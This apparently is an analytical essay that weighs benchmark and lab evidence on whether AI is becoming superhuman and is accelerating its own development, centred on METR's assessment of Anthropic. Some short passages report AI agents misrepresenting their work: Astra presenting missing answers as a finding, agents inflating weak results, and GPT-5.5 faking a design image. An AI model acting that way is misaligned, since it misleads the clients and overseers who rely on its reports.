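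GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex without hints, got 49 of the 50 problems right. Running the whole set cost $116.28, or about $2.33 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five agents got 21. Astra still got 46 without web access, which suggests it has memorized much of the physics literature. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so the scores are somewhat uncertain. If the 50 problems were a random sample of a larger set, Astra's true success rate could be from about 89% to nearly 100%.

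Astra had at first seemed to do worse. When the team checked several of its apparent errors, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no agent solved it.

This is superhuman in a narrow sense, because the problems range from fluid flow to particle physics and gravity, and no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best researchers at concrete calculation, even in specialized topics. The test can't really settle that, since a score near 100% doesn't show how far ahead of the experts a model is. But the model at least matches specialists in dozens of fields at once.

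This evidence counts against Lambert only a little. The problems are mathematical calculations, often with some programming, so he could reasonably file them under the two fields he has already conceded. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Before such a calculation can begin, someone has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. In the team's experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, the agents are also bad at switching to an easier one that is equally interesting. The team says it can't quantify these impressions, but they are very close to what Lambert says about hypotheses and intuition.

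The result is a bigger problem for the view that AI succeeds in mathematics because of proof checkers. Physicists have no such checker for most of this work, and Astra was right even where the answer key was wrong. Agents can evidently do a day's worth of expert calculation reliably without a checker. Training may still have relied on problems with known answers, so checkable results could matter much more during training than during use.

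Grading only final answers also misses part of what physicists do. *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark, has 43 problems that change the assumptions of a published theory and require a new analysis. *PHYRD* notes that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. In its tests, the remaining failures included missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as errors in algebra.

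Agents have also gone beyond routine calculations. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. People had already posed both problems, as with the famous conjectures. Lambert's forecast would face a much more serious challenge if a model posed a question that physicists dropped their own work to pursue.

### Office work at Epoch AI

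Office tasks seldom have a single right answer. Epoch AI tested models on such tasks by trying to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

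Epoch AI then graded the work against the requirements it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. This was still a failing score, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The failures had little to do with raw ability. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues similarly presented weak negative results as discoveries. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

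The one clear success was a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The result was the same with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch AI tasks in November. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. This fits Lambert's description of uneven skills well, but Epoch AI is only one small organization, and its work includes a lot of the research judgement that models are worst at.

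### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work and are worth over $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and paid about $580.

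Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test in which an AI agent gets a client's brief and files, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as that of the professional who did the original job. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Christiano gave a figure of around 40%, which would mean the rate had more than doubled again.

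That is very fast progress outside mathematics and coding. If it continued for another year, AI could match the professional on most of these projects, and Lambert's forecast allows for that. But the professional was a freelancer who charged about $23 an hour, so even a score of 100% would show only that AI is as good as the people clients ordinarily hire.

Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, which complicates Lambert's forecast. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. If length isn't what makes a task hard, the multi-year projects in the definition of general superintelligence may be less of a barrier. Still, the projects tested mostly took people days, and each came with a brief that someone had already written.

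Fable 5's costs look worse than its scores. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate, more than the average professional earned per project. At a 40% success rate, each would cost $375. A client would also have to pay someone to separate the good results from the bad, because AI can't yet do that reliably. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only the crude 3D model beside it revealed the deception.

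### Why the scores disagree

Other tests of professional work give wildly different results, partly because they grade so differently.

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | Mercor's own measure of success | 75.5%, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 11 of its own tasks | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65%, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
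| GDPx, November 2026 | 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law and biology | All-or-nothing success in law and finance | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 240 freelance projects | Work at least as good as the professional's | 15.8%, Fable 5 |
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | 91 tasks from office projects lasting weeks | Tasks with every requirement met | 3%, Fable 5 |

The highest score comes from *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of tests by Mercor, a training-data company that Lambert advises. The result is impressive because the tasks use real office software and can take a person several hours. But Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed an earlier version and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They concluded that high scores would not mean AI could do the whole job.

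The tasks in AA-Briefcase are much messier. A model has to work through thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, stronger models usually meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when someone combines several sources. This is odd, since they are good at combining scientific papers. Perhaps it's easier to find some interesting connection in a huge literature than to find every relevant one in a company's files.

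GDPx is designed to be hard. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where the strongest models should be most valuable. They note that safety filters lower some scores by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity.

Under all-or-nothing grading, a model can score low even when it meets almost every requirement. If a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, it will produce a perfect report only 36% of the time. At 99% per requirement, that rises to 82%. A low score on AA-Briefcase could therefore climb very quickly, and a model with a high score on a test with partial credit may still produce work that nearly always needs repair.

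Customers care whether a model answers correctly every time. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An analyst could use such a model every day and still have to check its figures.

### Where the results fall

| Work | Useful? | As good as a professional? | Better than the best experts? |
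|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | Yes | Yes | In breadth, and perhaps in accuracy |
| Searching scientific literature | Yes | Yes at finding papers, no at judging novelty | In speed and breadth |
| Proposing hypotheses in biology | Yes | In a few selected cases | No evidence |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Yes, with repairs | Only at basic charts | No |
| Freelance projects | Sometimes | On 15.8% of projects in July, and around 40% by Christiano's later figure | The test doesn't compare AI with the best |

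The last column has few entries outside calculation and search. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, comes to a similar view in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Reaching that level would be remarkable in 2026, but it would still fall well short of general superintelligence, because the definition covers only most experts and most tasks.

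The abilities in that column may not be worth much money either. At $600 a day, 50 days of a physicist's time would cost $30,000, and Astra did the work for $116. But few people buy calculations about black holes, so the total savings are small however good the model gets. A company that proved fish oil helped with Raynaud's would also have found it hard to recover the cost of the trials, because fish oil is a cheap supplement that anyone can sell.

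Breadth could be worth more in business. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a company that would make at least $20,000 in a year. It came up with a newsletter to tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues. No person would do that much reading for such a small product. Each step is easy, but doing so many of them cheaply is superhuman. If businesses like this succeed, they will show an economically valuable superhuman trait outside mathematics and coding, though Lambert has already described this trait in science.

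Lambert's qualification "economically valuable" also makes the possibility hard to rule out, because he could dismiss almost any new ability as unprofitable. A fair test would be whether clients would choose the model over the best human lawyer, analyst or designer at the same price. The results from Epoch AI's tasks and the freelance projects suggest that most would still choose the person.

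## Measured acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A model may help its developer build the next model faster even if it can't do Epoch AI's office work as well as an employee. For most of 2026, outsiders had to guess the size of this speedup from public benchmarks and what the labs chose to disclose. On 5 November, four weeks after Lambert's essay, METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

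METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. That makes its assessment the best public evidence on whether recursive self-improvement has begun to matter, but its estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and that its staff disagreed about it.

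### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw data well beyond benchmark scores, including records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over time, in both pretraining and RL. It also saw computing power by area of training, staff numbers, spending on agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also refused a few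 of METR's requests for data.

In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to go faster.

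METR has now seen the internal measures that Denain thought could give a lab an early warning, such as gains in pretraining efficiency, but the public hasn't. In September, Lambert had argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. METR came much closer to measuring it than most outsiders can, but anyone who uses its conclusion has to trust a good deal that they can't check.

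METR and Anthropic both have incentives that could skew what they report. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It is about to sell shares and may want investors to hear that it is speeding up, but it won't want regulators to think it is losing control.

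### A ruler with uneven marks

The public part of the case rests mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* says how sharply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one that is ten points better scores 73%. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together, so two models can share a scale even if they took different tests.

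Scores near the top of a benchmark do little to distinguish between models. With the same *a*, a model 40 points above the difficulty scores 98.2% and one 50 points above scores 99.3%, so a few badly written questions could hide the difference. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this point.

After October 2025, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. METR describes the acceleration as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

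However, a point need not represent the same amount of real improvement everywhere on the scale. If a point near the top represented only half as much improvement as one lower down, 29 points a year would be no faster than 15. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

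The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. The calculation with only Anthropic's models may have understated how good the early ones were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the lower figure misleading. At 1.4, a year's work brings less than five months of extra progress, compared with nearly eleven at 1.9.

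### Causes other than AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Anthropic was already using more of it every year, so that growth was part of the earlier rate of progress. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration, because a lab can always get a better model by spending more on compute.

The other causes are harder to separate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would have added 80 percentage points and everything else 20, so without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks the other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

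In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a more damaging explanation: Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from large-scale RL for reasoning, as OpenAI's did a year earlier. On the public version of the index, progress in the best models sped up about twofold in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress shows no such change in 2024, but it sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should be explained differently.

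This explains why the industry as a whole isn't moving at four times its old speed, which anyone who believes in two separate accelerations would have to explain. It also fits METR's remark that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, Anthropic had sold a model that reasons at length since February 2025, so the explanation works only if the large-scale version of that training came well after the first version. METR also looked at evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see, including progress in different stages of training, and still attributed most of the current speed to AI. That is a reason to favor METR's view, although outsiders can't examine the evidence.

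Another possibility is that Mythos, a new and larger family of models, lifted the index once when it arrived in spring 2026, without changing the trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this account. The unreleased models count against it, because they kept climbing at the faster rate through the summer and autumn. But a jump combined with a faster trend could still explain the data. In dprkay's version, the index jumps with Mythos and then rises at 1.63 times the earlier slope, which matches the data quite well.

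| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's calculation under other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's calculation with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay's trend after a jump with Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | About 2, perhaps 1.3–3 |

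All of these are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. The size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are much less certain.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model voted with emoji on how much it helped them, and on average they said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence. A more formal survey of 130 employees in March had found a median of four times with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high, The Decoder reports.

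By the company's count, its developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this increase implies a researcher's total output had more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

His result depends on each new line being worth as much as an old one. Suppose research output rises with the cube root of the amount of useful code. Eight times as much code would then double output, but if half of the new code is padding, output would rise by a factor of only 1.6. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

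Brinsa reports one researcher's account of the change, which is more informative than the polls. Previously, coding up a new idea could take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI's help they now test many more, as Lambert expected. This speeds up one part of the job, so the gain can be very large for the researcher and much smaller for the resulting model. METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life".

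Even so, Anthropic's public statements had described less acceleration than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly passed that mark. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR later said that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

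The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Lambert suspected that a San Francisco culture was feeding the alarm at the labs, but in this case the people inside had more worrying figures than they published.

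### OpenAI's spending on agents

OpenAI has published data about its own researchers, and Denain was most struck by their spending on Codex, which was doubling every month. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), recorded before METR's assessment came out, he took this as some evidence that the researchers were getting a lot of value from Codex, but not as strong evidence of an intelligence explosion within six months.

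OpenAI counted only Codex, and he worried that its researchers may previously have done similar work with ChatGPT. If someone moves $1,000 a month of use from ChatGPT to Codex, spending on Codex rises by $1,000 a month but total spending stays the same.

Growth at that rate can't last long. Twelve monthly doublings multiply spending by 4,096, so a researcher who began at $10 a month would be spending about $41,000 a month a year later. Part of the growth comes from people starting to use a new tool. Spending is also an input to research, so it would rise just as quickly if researchers set a hundred agents to work on ideas that seemed promising but led nowhere.

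A measure of output would be more useful. OpenAI's perplexity figures for pretraining are one such measure, but an improvement in them wouldn't show how much AI contributed to it, so outsiders would still need something like METR's interviews and staffing records.

Denain thinks the general case for AI accelerating AI, together with the public evidence, is enough to make the danger worth tracking. He finds it unclear when the feedback becomes strong, and neither Codex spending nor METR's doubling is enough to determine that by itself.

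### When a speed-up feeds itself

Economists have a simple way to describe the feedback. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *R* the effort that goes into research. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ is the return to effort. It is usually below 1, because two teams working at once partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the technology improves.

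Now let AI do the research, so that effort grows in proportion to capability. *R* can be replaced by *A*, and the growth rate varies as

*A*^(λ − β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down as capability rises depends on which exponent is larger. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.9, each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, a cut of 19%. If the two values are swapped, each doubling raises the growth rate by 23%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of either exponent for AI.

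If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 | λ = 0.9, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fourth | 22.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 5.2 months |

In the first column, AI keeps improving itself without reaching a ceiling, but a little more slowly each time, which is close to what Lambert means by lossy self-improvement. In the second column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about five years and four months. Something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the doublings before then.

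The two cases look nearly the same at the start, which limits what METR's finding can show. METR had expected that a clear acceleration would require a notable increase in inputs other than training compute, because returns diminish. With λ = 0.6, the formula suggests that research effort has to rise about 3.2-fold to double the growth rate. Agents could easily have supplied that much extra effort, whatever the value of β. If effort then stopped growing and β were 0.9, the growth rate would return to its old level once capability had risen about 2.2-fold. The speed-up lasts only if each better model adds enough new effort.

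If staff were 12 times as productive, as the self-reports suggest, and λ were 0.6, the growth rate should have risen about 4.4-fold, more than twice what METR found. Either staff overrate their own gains, which seems likely given how Anthropic collected the votes, or something other than staff effort is holding progress back.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made the argument for a large β in 2014. He thought that designing a better mind probably gets harder faster than the mind doing the designing improves. Suppose designing a system of ability *A* takes *A*² units of work, and a system of ability *A* does *A* units of work a year. Ability then rises in a straight line, by half a unit a year, because the work needed for each further gain grows in proportion to the designer's ability. Lambert expects progress to look roughly like that in hindsight.

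Naam also pointed to companies such as Intel, whose thousands of engineers with powerful computers are in some ways already a superhuman intelligence. Intel used its best chips to design better ones for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

There is good evidence that research on chips got harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. Lambert's first reason for friction, that successive gains under scaling laws require exponentially more resources, is similar.

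But Moore's law also supports the other side. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold over about 20 doublings. Progress kept a steady pace while effort rose 18-fold, so in the formula, 18^λ must roughly equal 1,000,000^β, which makes β only about a fifth of λ. Ideas got harder to find, but far more slowly than chips improved. On these numbers, progress would have accelerated if the chips could have replaced Intel's engineers. It didn't, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much of an engineer's thinking.

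So diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. For a sceptic to be right, either returns must diminish much faster in AI research than in chip design, or some part of the work must stay slow. The second possibility is more promising for Lambert. In models like Benjamin Jones's model of research in general, the tasks that AI can't speed up take a growing share of the time as everything else gets faster. Research effort then stops rising in proportion to *A*, and the feedback weakens even if β is small.

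METR looked for such obstacles and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This is evidence against friction appearing soon, but METR isn't confident in the assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Lambert's friction could also take effect after those 12 months, once the easy improvements have run out.

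### Chips for research or for customers

Computing power is the input to AI research that AI can least easily supply. A better model can propose better experiments, and a more efficient one can run more of them on the same chips, but neither can build a data center quickly. If each experiment takes a fixed number of chip-hours, the number a lab can run depends on how many chips it gives to research.

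Lambert doubts that labs can keep giving research a constant share of their growing supply of chips. Serving customers brings in revenue now, while research on future models brings it in later or not at all, and shareholders will be able to compare the two. Each agent that a researcher adds also uses chips that could serve customers.

A falling share wouldn't necessarily mean less research. Suppose a lab's computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the world's AI chips, while the share used for research drops from 60% to 50%. The lab would still have nearly 2.2 times as much computing power for research. That amount would stop growing only if the share fell to 23% in a single year. Lambert's argument therefore supports a slowdown in research computing growth rather than a halt. It becomes much stronger if the total supply grows more slowly, because labs would then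 have to choose between developing new models and serving current customers.

They might well choose the model. An extra chip for research is worth more when agents can use it well, so a company that saw its progress double would have good reason to give research a larger share of its computing. Tom's Hardware estimated that most of Anthropic's computing still went to research and development in the first half of 2026. The public can't easily track how that share changes. METR had also planned to check a different division of Anthropic's computing, between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

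Better algorithms make up for some missing chips, especially in small experiments. If a new method halves the computing power a test needs, the lab can run twice as many tests. But labs tend to use such savings for larger training runs, because the largest models are the ones they sell.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who has studied AI-driven acceleration for years, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either.

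The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, took it as a sign that the early dates were right. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, now has a baseline scenario in which the intelligence explosion happens in 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI has a later target and says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

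Todd's simple method has an obvious weakness. The share of work that AI leads can rise quickly at first, as people delegate the tasks that are easiest to hand over, and then more slowly. If it goes from 20% to 40% to 60% in three equal periods, a straight line reaches 100% after two more. But the last 20% may consist of the decisions that the earlier tasks were preparing for, and METR found that AI wasn't yet making those decisions alone.

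Ege Erdil expects much slower progress than Kokotajlo, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave that date in the debate that Patel published three weeks after METR's assessment, so both were looking at the same doubling that autumn. They can still disagree this much because, in the feedback formula, a small difference of opinion about λ and β, or about the tasks that stay slow, moves the date by many years.

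Mowshowitz expects real danger in 2027 but thinks there has been "too much updating". He has a point, since a company that doubled its pace over one year has not shown that it can do so again.

### What a doubling means for Lambert

METR measured progress using AECI, a collection of predefined, gradable problems of the kind Lambert already expected AI to master. The result fits his forecast of rapid progress, but it can't show whether models are becoming "dramatically different in nature". METR is unsure how far its estimate applies to broader work. Because AECI supplies the questions, it wouldn't measure whether a model had begun to choose good research questions itself.

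METR's findings are harder to reconcile with Lambert's preference for the name "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling" over recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR found that AI was mostly assisting people, as he describes, but that this assistance had probably contributed a large part of a twofold acceleration. Assistance can evidently do more than he suggested. He had described self-improvement as closer to a tool for keeping progress going while costs climb, but progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up considerably.

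Lambert also said that his view was close to Ngo's, in which superintelligence is at least eight years away. At twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, eight years would bring as much progress as 16 years at the old rate. In October he could treat eight years as a moderately cautious figure, but after METR's assessment the same forecast requires much more confidence that AI will still lack some important ability. He may still be right, especially if AI systems can get better scores without gaining that ability.

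It is still unclear whether self-improvement amplifies itself, which was Lambert's condition. If AECI keeps rising by 29 points a year, Anthropic's models will improve quickly but at a constant rate, which is the nearly linear progress he predicted, only faster. nostalgebraist's explanation also implies linear progress, since OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own change in slope in 2024. If self-improvement strongly amplifies itself, the trend should keep getting steeper. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and says it may have given them too little weight.

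The next year should help to tell these apart. A steady trend would add about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027, while a second acceleration of the same size would add about 55. The comparison would require Anthropic to let someone publish scores for its unreleased models again. It would also require harder benchmarks, because current ones may not have 55 points left to measure.
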